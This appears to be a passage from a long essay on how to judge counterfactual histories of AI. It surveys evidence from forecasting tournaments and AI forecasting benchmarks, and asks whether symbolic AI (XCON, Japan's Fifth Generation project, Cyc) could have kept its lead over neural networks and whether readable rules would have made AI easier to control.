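IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, based a programme called FOCUS on this idea. Analysts who review an intelligence failure have to judge what would have happened if they had worked differently, and they draw lessons from those judgements. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how accurate such judgements are.

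Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. In one task, forecasters received a 57-page report on 500 turns of the strategy game Civilization V, which the computer had played against itself. The Inca had become the strongest power, and forecasters were asked whether this would still have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The organisers knew how much difference the river made because they had replayed the game with and without it. Other questions concerned a simulated pandemic, a chess variant and the spread of imaginary species.

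Four teams competed. The control group was made up of students training to be intelligence analysts, who got no extra help with counterfactuals. The winning team, from the Good Judgment project, used 30 "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2 per cent in earlier contests about real events. They finished 0.6 standard deviations ahead of the students. The research firm Raytheon BBN used members of the public, who finished 0.37 standard deviations ahead of the students. A third firm's team did about as well as the students.

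This is encouraging, but the reason for the success is unclear. The superforecasters were included because they were already good at forecasting, so their success doesn't show that others could learn to do the same. Raytheon BBN's result is better evidence that a method can help, since its volunteers had no such record and followed a fixed process of working alone, comparing notes and working alone again. But the firm had also screened them for intelligence and open-mindedness.

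The organisers also let the Civilization forecasters run 50 games of their own, an advantage no historian of AI will ever have. Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters, began by counting how often civilisations reached various sizes. With six players in each game, he had 300 cases before he opened the report, while someone who asks whether symbolic AI could have kept its lead has only one.

Over the whole programme, IARPA had hundreds of people make such predictions. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports some detailed results for Raytheon BBN's method in an IARPA-funded contest, probably a later round of FOCUS. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 what-if questions. Each member made a forecast, discussed it with the others and revised it.

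Including both the first and the revised forecasts in the team's average improved accuracy more than any of nine other ways of weighting the members, even though the revised forecasts drew on more thought and discussion. The gain was tiny, at 0.0066 on the error score. Weighting members by how well they had judged the factual outcomes made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse, by 0.0019. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that people who are better at judging what happened are also better at judging what would have happened.

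### Changing one thing in a saved game

Karger later helped to build a similar test for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a written report on its five civilisations. For the counterfactual questions, they copied the saved game and either turned one civilisation's government into a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They then let the computer play on and scored the forecasts against what happened.

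Each model made one forecast without information about the change and another with it. If the model could predict the effects of the change, the second forecast should have been closer to the result. For all nine models in the comparison, the second forecast was closer on average. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the models were reacting to the change itself or just to the word "if", by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score stayed almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169 for the ordinary question. When they told it about the real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse, since a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The model was clearly responding to the content of the change, but in this run the information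 made its forecasts less accurate. Until someone explains the conflict with the average gains, the June results are weak evidence that models can reason well about counterfactuals.

Ordinary forecasts of the same games were not very good either. The nine models' average scores ran from 0.220, for GPT-5.1, to 0.313, so the best was only a little better than answering 50 per cent every time. The models could nearly always read present facts off the report correctly, so their difficulty was in forecasting. Errors were generally larger for later turns, with the average score rising from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to a peak of 0.287, then falling to 0.264 at 210 turns. This fits Levy's advice to keep the chain from antecedent to result short.

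Ten members of the public also answered 24 of the ordinary questions, about numbers of cities, technologies and treasuries in two games, by dividing their confidence among five ranges. Their combined error was 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by spreading their confidence evenly. Ten people are too few to establish how well people do at this, and they weren't asked about altered games.

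The June study also scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck affected the results. In November, a larger study with the same title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), replayed each saved world 1,000 times and tested 24 models on a city-building game, a disease simulator and Freeciv.

The disease simulator was the closest match to a historical counterfactual. The models received a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people, then forecast the number of new infections if 25, 50 or 90 per cent of them were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, though, only 7 of the 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations applied to the same report. Where reliable equations exist, using them is better than asking for anyone's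 judgement.

In the November study, models revised their forecasts about Freeciv games after learning a true fact about the later game. When the fact should have moved a forecast by more than 5 percentage points, they moved it in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they moved it by the wrong amount so often that, on average, the revisions didn't improve their forecasts. Many arguments about alternative histories of AI establish only a direction. Even if readable rules would have made AI systems somewhat easier to correct, it could be wrong to conclude that they would have made the world much safer.

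The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city game, the models' average forecasts for events with an average probability of 1.5 per cent ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. If people make the same mistake, their estimates of how often a given path would lead to catastrophe will tend to be too high, and comparisons between paths will be unreliable.

These figures probably understate what AI models can do. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, and they note that AI forecasters are now approaching the best human forecasters on real-world questions. The models also saw only a written report, while the replays started from the complete saved game, so the models could not have avoided some of their errors.

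The November study offers one piece of evidence that forecasting mistakes in a game carry over to real history. In Freeciv, the models set the upper end of their forecasts too low. Results should exceed a well-judged 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but they did so 56 per cent of the time when the models forecast 150 turns ahead. With historical American measles figures, forecast 20 weeks ahead, the rate was 82 per cent. This shared fault falls far short of showing that someone who judges altered games well would judge altered history well.

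Games also leave out much of what makes AI's history hard to judge. Freeciv has fixed rules, including a fixed list of technologies. Players can discover them at different times or in a different order, but can't invent a kind of science the programmers never thought of. A forecaster could score perfectly on Freeciv without having to address the dispute between inevitabilists and contingentists.

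### Predicting what the archives will show

Historians can test some of their judgements without a simulation by predicting the contents of documents they haven't seen. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2025), an article in the *American Historical Review*, calls these predictions retrodictions and proposes tournaments to test them. Organisers would collect recently released documents, give historians the background, and ask them to predict the documents' contents and state how confident they are. The organisers would then compare the predictions with the documents.

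Historians already make such predictions without saying so. One concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively stopped being an issue in 1940, as Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt grew closer. Archives in both countries later showed that the debts kept causing friction for decades. If the historian had stated in advance what the archives would show, and with how much confidence, others could have learned more from the mistake.

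Someone who doesn't want to organise a tournament can add a paragraph of predictions to an article, or publish them before visiting an archive. Britain's National Archives releases many government files after twenty years, so historians often know which files are coming. Writing predictions down first also protects against hindsight bias, because nobody can later claim to have expected the result all along.

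These tournaments would test how well historians understand the real past, but they wouldn't score counterfactuals, a distinction Gill and colleagues draw themselves. The British files contain an answer about the debts, but no archive records what would have happened if Roosevelt had cancelled them in 1940. A historian might predict every document correctly and still misjudge that alternative.

They could still help with counterfactuals indirectly, because a claim about what might have been usually rests on claims about what was. If somebody argues that a large symbolic AI project would have succeeded with two more years of funding, the project's internal records should show that its engineers were making progress when the money ran out. If the records show that the engineers had already given up on the central problem, the counterfactual loses most of its support. The person making the claim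 should say which they expect before anybody reads the records.

In the forecasting contests of the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 predictions, hedgehogs did no better than random guessing and foxes did a little better. Gill and colleagues report no tournament results, so it is too early to say whether the same is true of predictions about the past.

### Putting the evidence to use

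The 1.19 result suggests a simple precaution. Anyone who collects expert opinion on AI's alternative histories should ask two separate groups opposite questions. One group could estimate the probability, as of 1985, that neural networks would overtake symbolic methods by 2025, and the other the probability that they wouldn't. If the first group says 0.8 and the second says 0.4, the report should give neural networks a 60 to 80 per cent chance. A single group would probably make its two answers add up to 1, which would hide the inconsistency.

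To limit the effect of splitting, an analyst should divide the actual outcome as finely as the alternatives. It is unfair to compare six separate stories in which AI turns out safer with a single category called "what happened", because deep learning could also have won in several ways, led by different companies or in different countries. The analyst should also estimate the total probability of all the safer paths before looking at them one by one. If the separate estimates add up to much more than that total, the analyst should find out why before choosing between the two figures, because listing the paths sometimes reveals a possibility that deserves more weight.

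Anyone judging an alternative path should consider comparable cases before the details of the story, as Karger did. AI has only one history, so the cases can come from other technologies. Before judging whether symbolic AI would have held its lead, for example, one could list technologies that lost their early funding and count how many recovered within twenty years. The answer will depend on which technologies are on the list, so it is best to choose them before counting.

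Experts should write down their estimates alone, with reasons, before they talk to each other. Widmer and colleagues' result suggests keeping those first estimates in the average after the discussion, though the benefit is small. Gill and colleagues recommend that historians who work alone do a version of this by making an estimate, thinking hard about why it might be wrong, and then making another.

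Theoretical commitment is harder to guard against, because people don't see their own theory as a bias. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock suggests looking for what-ifs that help the other side. A liberal who disliked Ronald Reagan might admit that the Soviet Union could have survived without him, and a conservative who admired him might admit that it could have collapsed anyway. Someone who thinks symbolic AI would have been safer could try to describe the most believable history in which it led to a disaster, and someone who thinks deep learning was bound to win could try the most believable one in which it lost. If they can't think of one, the reason is more likely to be their commitment to the theory than the absence of any such history.

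## Symbolic AI: could it have gone far enough?

The most plausible alternative history in which symbolic AI kept its lead probably starts in the 1980s, when large companies were paying for it and most AI researchers worked on it. Two projects attempted part of that history, so not all of it has to be imagined. Japan's government spent ten years building computers designed for logic, and an American team spent four decades writing down common-sense knowledge.

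Symbolic AI is still used for narrow jobs such as calculating income tax. But to remain the leading approach, it would also have had to do much of what people now use neural networks for, such as recognising speech and answering questions in ordinary language.

### A program made of rules

In the late 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that typically had about 90 components, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and the parts would fit together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built R1, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists). DEC later called it XCON.

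One of its rules, slightly simplified, concerns the massbus, a channel that carries data to disk drives:

- **If** the current task is attaching drives to massbuses, and one drive has no massbus yet, and some massbus has room for another drive, and the program knows which cable would connect them,
- **then** attach the drive to that massbus.

R1 kept a description of the order and the computer it had assembled so far. It looked for rules whose conditions matched the description, applied one, updated the description and repeated the process until no rule applied. McDermott's *R1* (1980) reports that the program contained enough knowledge to identify the right action at each step. By 1986, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

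XCON still performed well as it grew, but engineers found it increasingly difficult to change. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years the program had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day.

Rules can interfere with each other. When several rules applied at once, R1 generally chose the one with the most specific conditions, so a new rule could stop an old one from working in some cases without anyone noticing. A program with 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, but an engineer has to know which ones do.

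Some of XCON's upkeep was needed because DEC kept bringing out new products. Any program that contained DEC's catalogue, symbolic or not, would have needed constant changes. DEC also designed a new language, RIME, to keep the rules in better order. XCON is good evidence that a rule-based program could do valuable work in a narrow field for years, but a general assistant would have needed rules about far more than computer parts.

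The market for expert systems crashed in the late 1980s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes this to their specialised hardware, which couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. But programmers could also run rules on desktop computers, and many businesses still do, so the crash helps to explain why symbolic AI lost money and prestige, but not why the surviving expert systems stayed narrow.

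### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers for "knowledge information processing", which its planners expected to be the main use of computers in the 1990s. They also wanted to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

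The project used logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Hanako is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yui's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Hanako is Yui's grandmother. The planners wanted machines that could make at least 100 million such inferences a second by using many processors at once.

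The engineers built parallel computers for logic. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised them for showing that logic could be a single, efficient framework for designing both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. But the project produced neither a commercial success nor a machine with anything like general intelligence.

Its defenders say that critics misunderstood its purpose. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that the aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and The New York Times reported that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. This is a fair answer to the complaint about sales, but it doesn't help show that symbolic AI could have kept its lead, because that depends on what the machines could do.

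Another explanation, that the engineers chose the wrong hardware, is less convincing now than it was in 1992. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that special machines for logic had little advantage. But ordinary computers have since become thousands of times faster, and the project gave its software away. If slow inference had been the main obstacle, somebody with a cheap modern computer should have overcome it.

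The remaining explanation is that the project worked on the wrong problem. A computer that draws conclusions quickly is of little use without the right facts and rules, and the project had no good way to get enough of them.

### Cyc

The American researcher Douglas Lenat had already reached a similar conclusion. In the 1970s and early 1980s he wrote programs that looked for new mathematical ideas and new rules of thumb. They started well and then ran out of interesting things to find. Lenat decided that they lacked the common sense people use to make analogies, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to supply that knowledge by hand.

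Lenat's team had to write down facts such as that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). Textbooks leave such facts out because every reader knows them. Lenat compared this work to priming a pump, because he expected that once Cyc had enough of these facts, it would understand written language, learn by reading, and eventually carry out its own experiments.

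The most detailed history of the project is Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, which allows a comparison between the team's forecasts and what happened.

| Date of forecast | What the team expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work | The team switched to encoding what the articles take for granted, and Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years |
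| 1991 | Reach about 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its engineers | Cyc had about 1 million assertions in 1995 |
| 2001 | Reach 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | Cyc had 24.5 million rules in 2017 and about 30 million assertions by 2022 |

In *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat said he was turning to commercial uses partly because of the "doneness" of Cyc. One use was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of reasoning for each choice. This is useful, but an ordinary expert system could do something similar. Liu found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over such systems, or that it had begun to learn by itself.

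Liu thinks secrecy made the failure worse. Lenat's company, Cycorp, never released the full system, published little about how it worked and never tested it on public benchmarks, so outsiders couldn't check or improve it. It did release a small part, OpenCyc, from 2001 to 2017, but little came of it. Academics found the system hard to use, which may partly explain the lack of interest.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of relying on neural networks alone, is more sympathetic. In the obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he calls Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and regrets that so many people dismiss Cyc or have never heard of it. But one can admire the attempt and still think it failed, and the missed forecasts are hard to explain away. If existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add, Cyc's growth should have sped up sharply. Liu estimates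 that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, a modest improvement for thirty years' work. Some of that improvement probably came from adding business rules that customers had already written down.

### The case for contingency

People who think symbolic AI lost by bad luck can point out that neural networks once lost in much the same way. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network, with US Navy funding. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks couldn't do.

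The simplest example is a perceptron that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, w₁ or w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold, t.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so t can't be negative.
- With either input on alone, it must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t.
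- With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is greater than 2t and therefore greater than t. The perceptron switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights avoids this. A second layer of artificial neurons does, but in 1969 there was no widely known way to train one.

Many people took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that its proofs didn't settle the matter by themselves, because researchers at the time interpreted them in different ways. He attributes the official verdict to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own leaders and funding to justify. He quotes a Navy research official on how much more money the defence agency ARPA gave symbolic AI than the Navy gave Rosenblatt, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron's Fall*.

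Olazaran's history shows that funding and authority can push an idea aside for years. In this case symbolic AI had the funding and authority, which makes it hard to argue that symbolic AI was the victim. Neural networks still came back in the 1980s, which suggests that symbolic AI's lead was not locked in.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a different argument in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software available at the time, even if other ideas are as good. Neural networks are her main example. They need to multiply and add huge numbers of values at once, which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, did it quickly. In 2012 researchers at Google used about 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections, and a year later a group at Stanford trained one of the same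 size on three machines with graphics chips.

A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar point about the earlier period, arguing that neural networks that worked twenty years sooner would have needed so much silicon that probably nobody could have afforded them. If so, giving Rosenblatt more money in the 1960s would not have made deep learning arrive much sooner.

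Hooker is persuasive about timing, since deep learning might well have taken off some years later if nobody had wanted realistic video games. But a delay alone would not have given symbolic AI a permanent lead, and symbolic AI had hardware of its own, including the Fifth Generation machines and desktop-sized computers built for the symbolic programming language Lisp. Cheap hardware may also tend to favour neural networks because a chip can easily do the same sum on thousands of numbers at once, whereas in a logic program the next step often depends on the last. If so, the hardware was less of a lottery than Hooker suggests.

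### The case for inevitability

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known argument on the other side. Sutton argues that over seventy years, general methods that use growing computer power have beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge usually helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later hinders further progress.

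One of Sutton's examples is chess, where the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Its victory was a defeat for researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess, but not for symbolic AI in general, because Deep Blue itself worked with explicit rules and symbols. Sutton's lesson therefore counts heavily against Cyc and much less against a symbolic system that could learn its own rules from data. Researchers have worked on such systems for decades, but their methods have worked poorly on messy data such as photographs.

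The history of speech, translation and vision supports Sutton better. In each field, people gave up hand-written knowledge before deep learning took off:

- **Speech:** From the 1970s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere estimated from recordings how likely each sound and word was to follow another. By the 1990s this was the standard approach.
- **Translation:** In 1990 an IBM group published a method that learned from parallel French and English records of the Canadian parliament. By 2007 Google had replaced the rule-based system it had been using with a statistical one.
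- **Vision:** In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a fast face detector that learned from examples which patterns of light and dark to look for.

The turning point for deep learning was a 2012 contest to label photographs, which Alex Krizhevsky's neural network won with an error rate of 15 per cent. The runner-up, which also learned from examples, had an error rate of 26 per cent. If Krizhevsky had never entered, a different learning method would have won, so removing his win from history doesn't bring symbolic AI back.

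*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) defends symbolic AI but lists three obstacles that held back AI based on logic. Programmers almost never have complete knowledge of a subject, few statements about the world are true without exception, and much of what a machine needs to know comes from images and sounds. Belle and Marcus think experts who write knowledge by hand are unlikely to succeed with images and sounds unless neural networks do most of the processing.

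A contingentist can reply that funders helped choose the winner. From the mid-1980s, the American defence agency that funded much speech research judged projects by their scores on shared tests, which favoured methods that learn from examples. If funders had instead required systems to give reasons for every answer, more symbolic researchers might have stayed employed. This is plausible for translation, where rule-based systems were already selling, but less so for speech, because customers would still have wanted the system that recognised their words correctly.

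### Comparing both accounts with the record

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what historians should find.

| | If luck and funding decided it | If the methods decided it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large symbolic projects | They were still improving quickly when the money stopped | They slowed down while they still had money | Cyc missed its forecasts for decades while people were paying for it |
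| Speech, translation and vision | They changed method together, after one lucky event | They changed separately and for their own reasons | They changed separately, between the 1970s and the 2000s |
| The approach that lost its funding | It faded away | It came back | Neural networks came back in the 1980s and again around 2012 |
| Faster computers | They helped whichever side had suitable hardware | They helped learning much more than hand-written rules | Both sides gained, but symbolic programs gained mostly on narrow, exact problems |

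This record mostly favours the inevitabilists. It shows that learning from data was very likely to beat hand-written knowledge at perception, but not that the successful method had to be deep learning or that it had to succeed in the 2010s.

The first row also needs more evidence than Cyc can supply. The internal records of other symbolic projects could provide it, and DEC's records of how long each change to XCON took would be a good place to start.

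### What a partial failure proves

Supporters of symbolic AI can fairly say that nobody ever tried it on the scale of deep learning. Cyc cost about $200 million over nearly forty years. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 alone had cost more than $100 million.

According to IEEE Spectrum, both symbolic AI and neural networks seemed to have failed by the 1990s. Someone who judged them by their results then would have been badly wrong about neural networks, and could have been just as wrong about symbolic AI.

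Suppose, for illustration, that we give symbolic AI an even chance of having been able to reach general usefulness with full funding. A small project was certain to fail if symbolic AI couldn't have succeeded even with full funding, and might still have had an 80 per cent chance of failing if it could have. Seeing the small project fail then lowers the chance that full funding would have been enough only from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent.

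Lenat's 1991 forecast is a stricter test, because he said what should happen at a particular size. Cyc passed 10 million facts without beginning to learn mainly by reading, which should have been surprising if his theory was right. If we give that result a probability of 30 per cent under his theory, instead of 80, the chance that the theory is right falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23 per cent. The team later raised its target to 100 million, which might have been enough. By Liu's estimates, the 70 million assertions still missing in 2022 would cost between $49 million and $350 million. Many technology companies could afford that, so a shortage of money can't explain why nobody has paid for them. More likely, investors saw too little sign that reaching the target would change anything.

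Symbolic AI also received most of the field's attention and money from the 1960s to the 1980s. Between 1983 and 1993, the American defence agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on a programme that included expert systems, chips and computer vision. This funding was small by 2020s standards, but neural networks received much less in the same period.

It is also unclear whether symbolic AI could have used much more money. According to an OpenAI analysis, the computing power used to train the largest AI systems doubled every 3.4 months after 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year, and companies could achieve this by buying more chips. The number of assertions in Cyc grew by 12 per cent a year, doubling about every six years, because people had to write most of them. A company could have hired 10,000 people to write rules for a decade, fifty times the labour that went into Cyc. Nobody knows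 whether those rules would have been fifty times as useful or would have contradicted each other, as XCON's engineers had reason to fear.

### Do the winners still need symbols?

Marcus argues that the symbolic side was right about something important. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic, and has claimed several successes for it in 2026. One example, from his April article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, is Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He found a large set of if-then instructions at its core, with 486 branch points, which he thinks the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised at once.

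Some of the older evidence for his view no longer holds. Belle and Marcus cite a 2022 study when they call the mathematical reasoning of large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, "brittle and unreliable". In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers described ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved with AI, including one he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. He stressed in his article, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that the models could find difficult proofs as well as counterexamples. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

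Marcus now argues about who or what deserves the credit. When OpenAI released a much larger batch of results in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a step towards general intelligence or might just be a clever use of Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he credits several months of guidance from Alpöge, as well as Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people have written in Lean's language.

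Mathlib in some ways achieved what Cyc attempted. Hundreds of people wrote down knowledge by hand in a form a computer could reason with, and the library became more useful as it grew. But mathematicians can define their terms exactly and prove their claims, which Lenat's team couldn't do for everyday knowledge. As Marcus says, it is hard to build anything similar for biology or business. Mathlib's success is therefore weak evidence that Cyc only needed more time.

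His critics think adding symbols by hand is still a mistake. Sutton told Nature, in an article republished by Scientific American, that "the bitter lesson still applies to today's AI", and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. But LeCun has also written, in a passage Marcus quotes in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, that everyone in deep learning accepts the need for symbolic manipulation. The two sides disagree about whether engineers should build it in or let the network learn it.

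Marcus has a good case that explicit programs make neural networks more useful. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its purely neural rival, though he notes that the hybrid was built for a specific purpose. But his definition of symbolic AI is so broad that it is hard to see what evidence would count against his claim. If the if-then instructions in Claude Code are symbolic AI, so is almost every computer program ever written. Belle and Marcus mention the question of whether adding an ordinary programming tool should count, but leave it open.

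Without its if-then instructions, Claude Code's language model could still write a program, though it couldn't run or test it, while the instructions couldn't write anything without the language model. The hybrids of 2026 show that symbols are valuable alongside a neural network that supplies most of the general ability, but they don't show that symbols could have supplied that ability themselves.

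It therefore seems unlikely that symbolic AI would have stayed ahead on its own. A combination of symbolic AI and statistical learning is much more plausible. If graphics chips had arrived ten years later, companies would have had longer to build products that used statistical learning to recognise words and images, and hand-written rules to decide what to do about them. By the time deep learning caught up, many would have had customers, trained staff and years of accumulated rules, and some would probably have kept the rules.

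## Symbolic AI: would it have been easier to control?

Suppose symbolic AI had overcome the obstacles that stopped Cyc, and by 2026 could do everything neural networks can do. Many people assume it would have been easier to control, because engineers could have read its rules. This assumption depends on readable parts helping people predict, correct and stop a system. We have some evidence about whether they do in small systems, but it is harder to say whether they would in a very large one.

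### Building from parts that people understand

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, has made one of the fullest cases for AI that people can understand. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he says that for most of its history AI resembled other branches of engineering. Researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and combined them. They could usually predict whether a design change would improve the system. Deep learning replaced this approach with training a whole network at once. Russell calls the result a black box because its internal workings are largely impossible to understand.

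His alternative is what he calls "well-founded" AI, not the hand-written rules of the 1980s. In *Community Perspective*, an interview for the AI2050 research fellowship programme, he defines this as AI that people can understand rigorously: how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He hopes to build it with probabilistic programming, in which the programmer writes an explicit model of how things in the world affect each other, with probabilities for whatever is uncertain, and a general procedure draws conclusions from it. AI2050's *Fellows Community* page calls this an "interpretable, safer, and more controllable alternative bet to modern deep learning".

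Russell expects an advantage from the way the parts fit together. An engineer who knows the strength of a bridge's beams and joints can calculate what the bridge will carry before anyone drives over it. Russell wants AI engineers to be able to derive a whole system's behaviour from its parts in the same way, instead of building the system and then testing it.

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell imagines an aviation industry that gives up on aeroplanes and breeds enormous birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The story explains well why a grown system is harder to vouch for than a designed one, but it assumes that someone knows how to build the designed one. Russell said in the same talk that he wasn't ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy a safer product,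 so for now his alternative is like one of Rickover's academic reactors, which exist only on paper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint more bluntly in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He says nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI, the huge grids of numbers that make up a neural network. Some people who share his view compare the problem to computer security. Programmers who want a secure program restrict how they write it from the start, because it is much harder to prove that an arbitrary program is secure.

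They sometimes illustrate this with the Collatz problem. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and then repeat with the result. Starting from 26, you reach 1 in 10 steps, but from 27 you need 111 steps and pass 9,000 on the way. For more than eighty years, mathematicians failed to prove that every starting number leads to 1.

The example shows that it can be extremely hard to prove something about a program after it has been written. But it also counts against the view that readable rules make a system predictable, because the Collatz rule is one line long and a child can follow it.

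### Readable models that match opaque ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has better evidence, because she compares systems that do the same job. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that people should stop using opaque models for important decisions when readable ones would do as well. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its makers keep its workings secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

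Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that would predict arrests. It found this one:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
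- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and people can see what they might object to in them. A defendant's lawyer can point out that the first rule treats a 19-year-old man with a clean record more harshly than a 30-year-old man with three offences, which would be hard to discover from a secret score.

Rudin argues that results like this occur because many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She finds that this often happens with tabular data, where every column already means something, such as age or number of offences. It is much less likely with photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, her group has built neural networks that support each answer by showing similar parts of training images. This makes deep learning easier to understand,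 but it doesn't help the case for symbolic AI.

Being able to read a simple model doesn't always help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

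The participants were members of the public, and engineers with months to study a system should do better. Still, in these experiments a readable model helped people predict what it would do but made them worse at correcting it. Advocates of symbolic AI tend to treat these two abilities as one.

### How much do the labels explain?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that models based on logic and probability look more readable than neural networks only because people have given their parts helpful names. He used a standard example in which rain or a lawn sprinkler can make a pavement wet.

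Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, the sprinkler runs on 30 per cent of days regardless of the weather, and either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is dry on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of days and wet on the other 51 per cent. If you see a wet pavement, the chance that the sprinkler ran is 0.3 ÷ 0.51, or about 59 per cent. If you then learn that it rained, the chance drops back to 30 per cent, because the rain already explains the wet pavement. This agrees with common sense, so the model seems easy to understand.

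If we replace "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet" with A, B and C, the computer still gets the same answers, but a reader can no longer tell what they are about. The same model might describe how exercise and a cool bedroom affect somebody's sleep. Wentworth thinks the hard part of understanding any model is finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. Engineers can label a part "tree", but they still have to check that it responds to trees and not, say, to anything green, just as they would with part of a neural network.

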